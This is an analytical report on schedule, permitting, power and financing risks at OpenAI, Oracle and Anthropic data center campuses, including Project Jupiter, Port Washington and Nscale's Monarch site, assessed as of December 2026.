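A week later, on September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl subsidiary developing the campus, citing potential delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its obligations, or postpones them, when something outside its control prevents it from meeting them.

BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters story, cites one unnamed person familiar with the lease. Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent during development and a higher one after completion. If power is late, the notice would extend the period of lower rent. Blue Owl would still collect the higher rent for as many years as planned, but starting later.

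Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. Reuters's source also said the company earns 9% a year on that during development, or $270 million, and expects about 11% after completion, or $330 million. A one-year delay would therefore reduce its return in that year by about $60 million. The gap between the rent during development and the full rent could be larger, since the full rent may also have to cover repayments of the project's debt.

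The debt is much larger, at $18 billion according to *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* (Salas, 2026). At an illustrative 7%, the interest would be about $1.26 billion a year once the developer had borrowed the full amount. Reuters's source said that Oracle remains responsible for the debt costs, although the headline suggests that the notice protects Oracle from the debt. If the source is right, the notice would spare Oracle only part of the cost of a delay.

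The notice does not end the lease, because the contract doesn't allow Oracle to terminate under any circumstances, according to the same source. This makes the financing safer for Blue Owl and the lenders, who would otherwise risk owning a data center without power or a tenant. Blue Owl responded that the notice "does not change the financial commitments" to the project.

Oracle may have to defend its use of the clause, because the contract made it responsible for securing power. It can argue that it had no control over the land commissioner's two refusals or the court's pause. Blue Owl could reply that Oracle chose to take the risk of relying on a pipeline without a route. The lease isn't public and neither company has reported a dispute, so the strength of either argument is unclear.

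On the day the notice became public, Oracle said Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule". That statement is compatible with the notice, which concerns potential delays. Contracts often require prompt notice, so Oracle's lawyers had reason to send it before they were certain of a delay.

It is unclear which schedule Oracle meant. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Reuters and Wheatley, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned opening, but Oracle had earlier promised the site for the first half of 2027. The dates may refer to different milestones, such as the first building and the whole campus. If they refer to the same one, the "planned schedule" already includes a delay of at least six months. Oracle also insisted in March that Abilene was on schedule, although most of the buildings there were late at the time.

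Oracle's shares fell by about 4% in response to the notice. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that Oracle might have to wait longer for revenue it was counting on, and that its cash position was the most precarious of any large cloud company.

### After the notice

In October, emails between state officials and the project's staff showed that new modeling had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants from the fuel cells, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) concluded that the November decision on the air permit might be delayed.

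Oracle and the developer quickly proposed a new design for the plant. It would cut permitted greenhouse gas emissions by more than 3 million tons a year, according to their press release on WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*. That fits the earlier projection, since 35% of 10.1 million tons is about 3.5 million. But a permit sets a maximum, so lowering it doesn't necessarily mean the plant will use less gas. The change could help the application succeed, but it also gave officials a revised design to review a little over five weeks before their deadline.

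Meanwhile, work on the data center continued. Photographs from mid-October show crews beside its cooling equipment, and Oracle announced that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). But construction of the power plant had not begun because the developers were waiting for the air permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). The campus was heading toward having a finished building that stood idle for lack of electricity.

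The permit was still undecided on October 30. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called the timetable unrealistic and reported that neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether to change it.

The pipeline missed its stated date of August 15, and its new date is still ahead. The campus has not yet missed a stated date, but opening in the first half of 2027 now looks very unlikely, because the developers would have to install an enormous fuel cell plant within months of receiving a permit and gas. Opening in 2028 remains possible if Transwestern's new date roughly holds. If FERC has to start a longer study, or the trust land ends up in court, SemiAnalysis's upper estimate of two years is more realistic, and much of the campus might not have power until 2029.

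### Shackelford County, Texas

Vantage's Frontier campus, northeast of Abilene, uses on-site power on a similar scale, but there is much less evidence of trouble there. Cleanview reports that Vantage has ordered more than 670 piston engines with a total capacity of 2.58 GW. When Vantage announced the campus in August 2025, it planned ten buildings and 1.4 GW. The engines could supply 84% more than that, which seems too much for a reserve alone, so Vantage may be planning a larger campus or intending to use some of the engines elsewhere.

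Small engines suit a campus that opens in stages. If the ten buildings draw equal power, each needs about 140 MW, and 37 engines could supply that with no spares. Vantage can power the first building with a small part of its order, while a campus that relies on a few large turbines may have to wait for one of them.

Vantage promised to deliver the first building in the second half of 2026, so it was not late as of December 5, even if Vantage had not yet delivered it. Cleanview's article lists the problems at Abilene, Project Jupiter and the New Jersey site but mentions no delay in Shackelford County.

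Even if Vantage met the date, OpenAI wouldn't immediately get much computing power, because Vantage has promised only the completed building. If filling it with servers takes three months, as Epoch AI assumed for a building at Abilene, a building handed over at the end of December would be fully operating in spring 2027 at the earliest.

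## Permits and local opposition

Project Jupiter's developers began work in New Mexico without an air permit for the power plant or an approved pipeline route. They could because no single office approves a whole campus. Local officials may let a developer put up the buildings while a state agency is still deciding whether the site can have electricity. Work on OpenAI's campus at Port Washington, Wisconsin, also began without a needed approval, in this case for a power line.

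### Who has to approve a campus

The details differ by state, but most large American campuses need the approvals in the table.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | Township, city or county | A vote against the project, or a lawsuit |
| Air permit | State environmental agency | An incomplete application, or a public hearing |
| Water and wetlands permits | State environmental agency, sometimes with a federal one | Missing studies, or an order to stop work |
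| Large power contract or special rates | State utility commission | A full hearing, or a request to reconsider |
| Transmission line | State utility commission | Route changes, or landowners' objections |

Zoning rules set what an owner may build. Developers often want farmland for large campuses, so they have to ask local officials to rezone it or annex it to a nearby town. These officials are elected and have wide discretion, so residents have the most influence at this stage. A refusal usually ends a project or sends it elsewhere. According to CROWE (2026), a research center at the University of Wisconsin, the Wisconsin village of DeForest rejected annexation for a $12 billion campus proposed by the developer QTS, and Microsoft withdrew from Caledonia. Neither place had a partly built data center that needed the approval.

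State environmental agencies have less discretion because they generally have to grant a permit if the application meets the legal limits. Opponents therefore try to show that the application is incomplete or that its pollution estimates are wrong. The hearing takes time even if the opponents lose.

Utility commissions, which regulate electricity companies, may have to approve both the power line to a data center campus and the terms on which the campus buys power. The line can be harder to approve than the campus because it crosses many people's land. If an owner refuses to sell, the utility may have to use eminent domain, which applies only to land for a public use. Landowners near Port Washington have opposed a line that mainly serves one data center. In E&E News' *Data center ‘extension cord’ draws landowners’ ire*, the energy law scholar Alexandra Klass called it "a little risky" to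 justify a line by a single private customer, but added that utilities have a duty to serve large customers as well as small ones.

Opponents can also sue after an approval. A lawsuit doesn't usually stop construction unless a judge orders a halt, but lenders may hesitate while the case is open.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) counted more than 12 proposed moratorium bills in the spring of 2026, and more than 140 local groups that were blocking or delaying over $60 billion of investment. A moratorium temporarily stops officials from granting new approvals, so it threatens a proposed campus much more than one that already has its permits. Like the count of 47 troubled projects, the $60 billion includes both projects that opponents stopped and projects they only slowed.

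### The line to Port Washington

Vantage is building a campus called Lighthouse in Port Washington, a city of 13,000 on Lake Michigan, with Oracle as the tenant and OpenAI as the user. Its first phase will draw 1.3 GW, of which 902 MW will reach the computers.

Residents opposed the project at city hall. Stahl (2025) reported in *All Power Lines Lead to Port Washington* that hundreds came to a council meeting on October 7, 2025, and that many could not get in. Construction went ahead anyway, and by October 2026 two buildings had been topped off.

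The power line has caused far more trouble. The local utility, We Energies, could not supply the campus from its existing network, so it turned to American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin. ATC proposed 90 to 107 miles of new and upgraded lines and four or five new substations. It can't start building without a certificate from the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator.

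ATC applied in September 2025 and refiled in November after the commission questioned whether the application was complete. Under Wisconsin law, the commission has 180 days to decide after declaring an application complete, and its chair can add another 180. The commission declared ATC's application complete on December 15, 2025, so it had until about December 10, 2026, at the latest. ATC wanted the line ready by December 2027.

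ATC then kept changing the plan, redesigning routes and adding temporary lines to prevent outages during construction. It added or replaced 564 documents, according to Wallstreetcn. Adam Ingwell, who coordinates the commission's environmental reviews, testified that he could not recall a comparable case with so many revisions. On July 1, 2026, the administrative law judge ordered ATC to make clear what had changed. Some other parties eventually asked the commission to withdraw its finding of completeness.

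On August 6, the three members of the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin voted unanimously to close the case on ATC's $1.4 billion data center power line. The decision ended the legal deadline and canceled two public hearings due later that month. It was "not a denial of the project", according to the commission's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026), but ATC would have to file a new application. ATC said the commission had never done this in its 95 years, according to Tomich's *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (2026).

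ATC had argued that its revisions were routine. Its lawyers pointed to a solar farm that the commission had approved in March despite a late redesign that moved a substation, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). The commissioners replied that at some point changes add up to a different project. Summer Strand, the commission's chair, blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations".

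Opposition was only part of the reason for the restart. Landowners had organized against the line, and ATC said it had changed its plans partly in response to public comments. But the commission objected to how ATC presented the changes, and a more settled application might have gone ahead despite the same opposition. ATC had filed early to meet the data center's schedule, and the unfinished design ended up delaying ATC.

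### How much later the power may come

ATC filed its new application on September 18, 2026, and the commission had until October 19 to rule on whether it was complete. If the commission accepted it that day, the deadline for a decision would be April 17, 2027, or October 14, 2027, with the extension. That would delay the latest possible decision by about ten months, from December 2026 to October 2027. If the commission again found the application incomplete, the delay would be longer.

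The commission will probably use most of that time. In comparable cases, it took 355 to 358 days to decide on lines of the same voltage after declaring the applications complete, according to Wallstreetcn. It may be able to reuse some earlier work, since it announced the final environmental impact statement on July 17, less than three weeks before the restart (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, 2026). However, the new application has different routes.

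*The Register* reported on October 2 that the research firm Aterio had worked out three scenarios for the campus. ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026) gives the dates.

| Aterio's scenario | Partial power | Full 1.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base case | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Slow review | June 2028 | April 2029 |

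Oracle had promised to deliver capacity to its customer in the second half of 2027. In the base case, partial power arrives in December, leaving Oracle only weeks to connect and test the equipment. Aterio expects computing to ramp up in the first quarter of 2028 under this scenario, which would delay the first capacity by up to three months.

The base case looks too optimistic. Power arrives about eight months after the April deadline in the base case, and about eight months after the October deadline in the slow case. The base case therefore seems to assume that the commission will decide within the first 180 days, which would be unusually fast. The slow case is more likely, given the commission's record. Computing would then start in the summer of 2028 at the earliest, at least six months late.

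Even in the slow case, ATC would have to build the line quickly. The commission approved a similar ATC project in Dodge County on November 3, 2025, and ATC then expected to start building in January 2026 and finish by July 2027, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Dodge County Distribution Interconnection Project*. That schedule allowed 20 months from approval to completion. If the Port Washington line took as long after a decision in October 2027, ATC would finish it in June 2029.

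The same comparison suggests that the restart probably isn't the only reason the full line will be late. Even if the decision had come in December 2026, as originally planned, work at the same pace would have taken twenty months and finished in August 2028, eight months after ATC's target. ATC could build faster by paying for overtime, or connect part of the campus before completing the whole line.

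A late power line wouldn't necessarily delay the whole campus by as much, because Vantage and Oracle also need time to fill the buildings. In May, before the restart, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026) projected that the site would reach 902 MW of IT power in the last quarter of 2028. In Aterio's base case, full grid power arrives in October 2028, roughly when the campus would have needed it. In its slow case, the last buildings would wait about four to six months for power.

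*Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the first 310 MW and 2029 for full power. The 2027 date matches Aterio's base case, and the 2029 date matches its slow case. If the commission takes its usual time, the 310 MW will slip to 2028.

The companies have said little about the new dates. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service (2026) reported that shortly before the August vote, the head of We Energies' parent company told investors the campus was on track to open as soon as late 2027. After the vote, ATC said it was disappointed, and in September it said it had "substantially improved" the application. Oracle did not respond publicly to Aterio's findings, according to Wallstreetcn. Techstrong.it says the campus will be completed in 2028, but that date can't be compared directly with the 2027 promise, which was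 for first capacity.

As of December 5, 2026, Port Washington was forecast to miss its date but had not yet done so. The forecast is well supported because it rests on legal deadlines and the commission's past behavior, and Vantage can do little on the building site to change either.

### Who pays for the line

ATC's estimate for the project rose from $1.39–1.67 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion. *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever* (Schulz, 2026) attributes roughly $1.1 billion of the new figure to equipment at one substation that will steady the grid when the data center's demand swings. Without that equipment, the estimate would be $1.38–1.62 billion, so the cost of the lines and substations themselves has barely risen, unless the first estimate also included some of this equipment.

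ATC's application states that Oracle will pay for the stabilizing equipment. The state commission can't guarantee that, because federal regulators set transmission rates. Tom Content, who runs the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, wants to know whether data centers will be billed for all the costs they cause. He noted that We Energies' largest existing customer uses less than 100 MW, while the Port Washington campus could eventually need 3,500 MW.

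Oracle's dispute over financial guarantees came from the same worry. In the spring of 2026, the commission approved special rates for very large customers and required those with credit ratings below A- to provide security in case they leave. Oracle, rated BBB-, offered a letter of credit for 10% of its $7 billion guarantee and a promise from the parent company for the rest, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says one AI data centre could cost it a $7bn power*. It also went to court but later dropped the case, so the requirement stands. The guarantee could cost Oracle more than $100 million a year.

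Public pressure clearly affected these terms. In a statement from the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said he doubted the utilities would have moved as far as they did without the "large and loud engagement." There is no sign that the argument over guarantees delayed construction. It made the campus more expensive, which matters to Oracle, but did not change when the power would arrive.

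### Saline Township, Michigan

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, refused to rezone farmland for a Stargate site. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled the following month and let the project go ahead. The developer accepted limits on the site and agreed to pay for local services and farmland preservation.

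A small township has good reason to settle such a case, since it may face large legal bills and could lose control over the design if it loses in court. The lawsuit therefore helped the developer. OpenAI and Oracle announced the site only after the settlement, so the zoning dispute could not have made them miss a published date. It may have delayed the developer's private plans by a few weeks.

The dispute then moved to the power contracts. The utility DTE Energy asked Michigan's regulators for expedited approval to supply 1.4 GW, and the regulators agreed unanimously on December 18, 2025, after a contentious hearing. Dan Scripps, the commission's chair, said the contracts would bring "a net financial benefit to DTE's other customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025).

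Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the commission to reconsider its approval. *Michigan AG Urges Revisit on Oracle Data Center Power Plan* (Saul and Ford, 2026) reported that she objected to the short review and was concerned about the contracts' effect on electricity prices. Such a request doesn't normally suspend an approval by itself. Nothing in either dispute points to a delay in construction.

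Michigan's faster review gave opponents less opportunity to examine the contracts, which was part of Nessel's complaint. Wisconsin's commissioners gave the public more time, which delayed the data center. But the comparison doesn't prove that Wisconsin's regulators are slower, because they were reviewing a project that crosses people's land, while Michigan's were reviewing contracts.

### How many months permits have cost

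There is no good evidence that problems with local zoning or building permits had reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's computing capacity by early December 2026. Abilene is the clearest case of an OpenAI site missing its date, and its known problems were with construction, power and equipment. Texas had approved the site's gas plant within days. At Anthropic's Indiana campus, the state's order over wetlands did not prevent Amazon from reaching a gigawatt first.

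*OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reported on August 14 that a problem with the electricity supply had delayed the project. State regulators approved the power contract later that month. The first power isn't due until 2028, so a delay of a few weeks in 2026 should make little difference.

State approvals threaten the schedules more than local ones do, and most of their effect is still to come. In New Mexico, refusals of the pipeline route helped delay the gas supply by five and a half months. In Wisconsin, the restart pushed back the latest date for a decision on the line by about ten months, and will probably delay the first computing by at least six months. Neither campus had missed an opening date by December 2026.

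Shortages of labor and materials may have delayed OpenAI's data centers more than permits or local opposition have. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some of these data centers from 2027 to 2028, largely because of such shortages, according to unnamed people familiar with the work (*Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, 2025). Wisconsin's regulators restarted their review eight months later, so that decision can't have caused the change. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists the same shortages alongside local opposition as threats to high-profile projects.

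## Finance and delivery deadlines at Anthropic's sites

Anthropic owns little of the equipment it relies on. According to the prospectus for its planned IPO, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases totaling about $321.4 billion for capacity still to come (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies must first pay for those buildings and chips, mostly with borrowed money, so a site can be late because its developer couldn't get a loan.

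### From a lease to a loan

A data center earns nothing until it opens, and few developers can pay for a large one themselves, so they usually look for a tenant first. Once the tenant signs a long lease, the developer sets up a separate company that holds only that project. The company borrows from banks, insurers and investment funds, pays the contractors, and repays the lenders from the rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the building. Bankers call this project finance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it works at five sites for Anthropic.

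The size of the loan depends on the rent. If the developer has to repay it in equal yearly amounts before the lease ends, then:

loan = (yearly rent after costs ÷ safety margin) × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Here r is the interest rate, n is the length of the lease in years, and the safety margin is the number of times the rent must cover the payments. Suppose a 100 MW building costs $1 billion and brings in $130 million a year after costs on a ten-year lease, and the lenders want a margin of 1.3. At 8.5% interest, the developer can borrow about $656 million and must find the other $344 million elsewhere. At 5.75%, it can borrow $745 million and must find $255 million. A small company may therefore be able to build only at the lower rate.

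### Why a young tenant needs a guarantor

The lenders in this example depend on the tenant to keep paying for ten years. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent 55% of that on computing, down from 160% of revenue in 2025. But it's hard to tell from a few quarters of rapid growth how the company would cope with a slump. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills are fixed. If a slump made Anthropic stop paying, an AI data center might also be hard to rent to someone else.

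A guarantor reduces this risk by promising to cover part of the loss. A loan for chips provides the clearest evidence of what such a promise is worth. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip company that benefits from TPU sales, backs $30 billion of the debt. The largest part with its backing pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI notes that this difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the lenders with Broadcom's backing also get repaid first.

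Google has a similar interest in data centers that use its chips. Early in 2026, The Information reported that Google was guaranteeing debt and leases at some of them so that newcomers such as Fluidstack could borrow more easily. Nvidia had not done this on a broad scale.

These guarantees still leave lenders exposed to late construction. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease does. Until then, the lenders rely on a promise from the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the work. The debt carries 7.75% interest, a rate Epoch AI attributes partly to possible construction delays.

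### The Fluidstack sites in New York and Texas

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centers with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York. Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* reported that the data centers were expected to come online "throughout 2026". Anthropic did not disclose their exact locations. Newsday reported that TeraWulf, which also develops cryptocurrency mining sites, had already announced Google-backed projects with Fluidstack in the same two states. TeraWulf declined to comment.

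Epoch AI's August 2026 analysis lists five data centers that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic. The debt for the sites and the TPUs totals $49.7 billion, close to the announced $50 billion.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
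| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

Lake Mariner is the New York site. Abernathy and Barber Lake are both in Texas, so the announcement could have referred to either or both. The other two sites were probably among the "more sites to come" that Anthropic mentioned. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for investors in June, places the data centers for the leased TPUs in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, which is consistent with Epoch AI's list.

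At least one dedicated data center was running by late October 2026. Anthropic's prospectus describes the Anthropic Direct program, in which the company leases chips itself and partners operate the buildings. According to Global Data Center Hub, the prospectus says the first such facility began operating in 2026 and names Fluidstack as a developer and operator. The facility is therefore probably one of the five, but Global Data Center Hub doesn't give its name or size.

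The chip loan suggests that much of the capacity was always going to come later. Epoch AI wrote in August that the first racks were being deployed and that lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If spending is roughly proportional to the number of chips, 30% of the chips would arrive after that.

There is no good evidence that the Fluidstack sites have missed a date. The phrase "throughout 2026" sets no deadline for an individual building, and the year isn't over. If either state still has no working site on January 1, 2027, Anthropic will have missed the date for that state. For now, the confirmed capacity at these sites is small compared with New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the buildings and capacity passed 1 GW in March.

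TeraWulf has a strong reason to finish quickly. Interest on Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion debt is $248 million a year, or about $21 million a month, and Fluidstack starts paying rent only as TeraWulf delivers the buildings.

### Preliminary leases for another gigawatt

Anthropic's letters of intent for more than 1 GW, signed by June 2026, are at a much earlier stage. Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Preliminary Leases for Over 1GW of U.S. Data Center Capacity* relays reports that Anthropic was negotiating with Google for a rent guarantee, which neither company confirmed, and that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were part of the financing. According to Parameter, the guarantee would assure landlords that a $2 trillion company stood behind the payments.

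A letter of intent is poor security for a construction loan because the tenant can drop it. A developer may use one to show that a customer is interested, but most lenders will want a binding lease before they release much money. The letters suit Anthropic's stated strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" because they reserve space for chips that Anthropic doesn't have to choose yet.

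It is unclear whether Google agreed to guarantee these leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, but does not connect any of it to particular sites.

Anthropic has also found data center owners with plenty of their own money. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC, a Singaporean state investor, would own new data centers and lease them to Anthropic long-term, at first mainly in the United States. In another deal, Anthropic itself guaranteed a data center provider's contract to buy electricity for up to $500 million.

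### How a funding gap becomes a delay

Developers have to make regular payments to contractors and put down deposits on transformers and generators long before they collect rent. If a loan closes six months late, the developer may order equipment six months late, and the equipment then arrives at least that late. The delay can be longer if another buyer has taken the earlier factory slot. A company with enough cash can avoid this by ordering before the loan closes, but it risks owning equipment for a project that never goes ahead.

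Delivery deadlines can make the loan harder to get. An AI company that needs computing by a certain date will want the right to leave if the building is late. A construction delay could then also mean losing the tenant whose rent was supposed to repay the loan, so lenders may ask the developer to put in more of its own money, or charge a higher rate. Negotiating these terms takes time, which leaves less of it before the deadline.

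The Information reported that investors and cloud companies were asking for "step-in rights", which let them take over a project if the developer struggles. Lenders are even safer if the tenant can't leave. Oracle reportedly can't leave its lease in New Mexico, where the force majeure notice only postpones the full rent.

### Monarch, West Virginia

Anthropic's contract for the Monarch campus has both a large funding gap and a delivery deadline. Nscale (2026) announced in March that it had bought the campus and signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW of computing. Nscale planned to have 2 GW of power there by the first half of 2028 and about 8 GW in 2031.

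Microsoft withdrew from Monarch over the summer. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had been reviewing its data centers and how much of their power came from on-site generation. The withdrawal was separate from Microsoft's exit from Nscale's site at Loughton. Google also held talks about Monarch but dropped them after reviewing its own computing needs and spending.

In August, Anthropic took the first of Nscale's three planned buildings, with about 460 MW, for roughly $45 billion over six years. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the building will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and should go live by late 2027. Nscale's shareholder Aker disclosed a contract of this size without naming the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.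 Nscale's prospectus later put its agreements with Anthropic at up to $44.6 billion.

That sum is a maximum. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026) reports that it covers four contracts and that payment depends on delivery and service availability. Nscale therefore has to build most of the capacity before it collects most of the money.

### The missing $30 billion

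Nscale had no committed financing for its Anthropic contracts when it filed its prospectus on September 18, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). It needs at least $30 billion in debt and equity to complete the work. In the first half of 2026, it lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "will require additional capital". Nscale had only 55 MW online, so the first building at Monarch would be more than eight times its existing capacity.

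Nscale may not need all the money at once. Channel Insider puts the cost of the 1.35 GW campus at $71 billion, including $47 billion for AI chips. At the same ratios, the first building would need about $16 billion for chips and $8 billion for everything else. This $24 billion total is lower than the $30 billion, perhaps because the $30 billion also covers works that all three buildings will share. Nscale could start with about $8 billion and borrow for the chips as they arrive, as Anthropic's partners are doing with the TPUs.

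Lenders have agreed to finance Nscale's other sites. On August 31, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion in investment-grade loans for sites in Texas and North Carolina. But those loans mainly pay for chips and related equipment, and they total a tenth of what Monarch needs. Monarch also needs a power plant. The Information reported that Nscale plans to link roughly 1,000 Caterpillar gas generators and supply them from two nearby pipelines. This plan exposes the project to some of the risks seen in New Mexico.

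Monarch's use of Nvidia chips may also make the site harder to finance. Google has an obvious reason to guarantee rent at a site full of its own TPUs, but much less reason to do so at one full of Nvidia chips. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Nscale through convertible notes or nonvoting shares, alongside $2.1 billion in notes for other investors. That gives Nscale cash, but Monarch's lenders still have no guarantee from Nvidia that anyone will pay if Anthropic stops.

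Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. Monarch, a single project by one developer, doesn't disprove this. But Google or Broadcom backed most of the debt Epoch AI examined, so its conclusion is less reassuring for a young developer without such a backer.

### Could Anthropic leave?

According to 정, the *Financial Times* reported on October 18 that Anthropic could end the contract if Nscale failed to raise the money or missed its delivery deadline. Nothing in that account suggests that Anthropic had threatened to leave. The next day, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two companies were discussing the second contract, worth about $45 billion (quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal*, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic still wanted more capacity from Nscale.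 Because its payments depend on delivery, Anthropic would lose little by keeping the first contract while it waits, but it would be short of computing capacity if the building never opened.

In early December, news reports said that Nscale had postponed its initial public offering (IPO) from 2026 to 2027. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the postponement to unsteady investor confidence and construction problems in Britain and Norway. March is the most likely month, though 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) notes that the date could still change.

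Nscale had hoped to raise up to $3 billion from the IPO, only a tenth of what it needs for Anthropic. That money would also make a much bigger loan easier to arrange, because lenders want a project to have shareholders who take the first losses.

None of the reports on the contract describes construction progress at Monarch, so its schedule is hard to judge. If the main work has to wait for an IPO in March 2027 and then takes the usual 12 to 18 months, the building will open between March and September 2028. Late 2027 is still possible if Nscale is already building with other money. However, the first two buildings at Abilene took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest pace Cleanview has measured. Together they had less than half of Monarch's 460 MW. Even at that pace, Nscale would have to be putting up the frame by about now to open in late 2027.

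As of December 5, 2026, Monarch was unfinished but not late, because its first promised date was still about a year away.

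## What 20–30 MW sites can and cannot supply

Anthropic may have to wait until 2028 for the 460 MW at Monarch. A 25 MW site would supply only about 5% of that, but it might be ready within months if its building already had power. The benefit depends on how many such sites a company can find and what work it can move to them.

### Why a small block can be ready sooner

A 20–30 MW site is about the size of one hall on a gigawatt campus. Data Center Frontier's *Inside NVIDIA’s Vision for AI Factories* describes a 2025 talk in which Nvidia's Wade Vinson showed drone footage of a campus, apparently Abilene, with halls of 25 MW each. Four of them would make up one of Abilene's 103 MW buildings. Vinson called such a hall "not so different from the smallest data centers", and the equipment inside can be much the same. Unlike a small site, though, a new campus also needs transmission lines, a large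 substation and sometimes a power plant.

A small tenant can avoid most of that by using spare power at an existing site. A landlord may have an empty hall, or a grid connection that can carry more power than current customers use. The site already has a substation and backup generators, and the owner holds most of the permits.

Building small saves much less time if the site has no power yet. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) puts the average wait for a grid connection at more than four years in the main data center markets, and it compares cities using new sites of only 50 MW. A 50 MW data center takes 18 months to build on average. A company that applied for a connection in one of those markets in September 2026 could still be waiting for power in late 2030, even for a fairly small site.

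Sites with spare power are scarce. In January, JLL put occupancy at 97% worldwide and vacancy in the Americas at about 1%. The world had about 42 GW of leased data centers in 2025, so the vacant 3% would be about 1.3 GW, enough for some 50 sites of 25 MW. The Americas have about half of the world's data center capacity. If they also have half of the leased capacity, the vacant 1% there is about 210 MW, enough for eight sites.

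Many other companies want the same space, and some of it is probably in blocks much smaller than 25 MW. But vacancy figures may not include power that tenants have reserved but don't use. The same assumptions imply a vacancy rate of about 5% outside the Americas, which may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic looked in Europe.

### The work that remains

A hall with power still needs cooling, racks, a network and computers. Describing a new modular design, NVIDIA (2026) says all of these, along with storage, must work together before an AI system can produce anything.

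Cooling is probably the biggest job in an older building. JLL expects the average rack's power draw to triple to 45 kW by 2030, which implies about 15 kW today. One of Nvidia's newest AI racks draws more than ten times today's average, and air can't carry away that much heat. The owner has to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and often more cooling equipment outside. Floors may also need strengthening because the racks are very heavy.

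Technicians connect the racks inside the hall with thousands of network cables. The site also needs fiber-optic lines to the AI company's other data centers, preferably along two separate routes so that one cut cable doesn't disconnect it.

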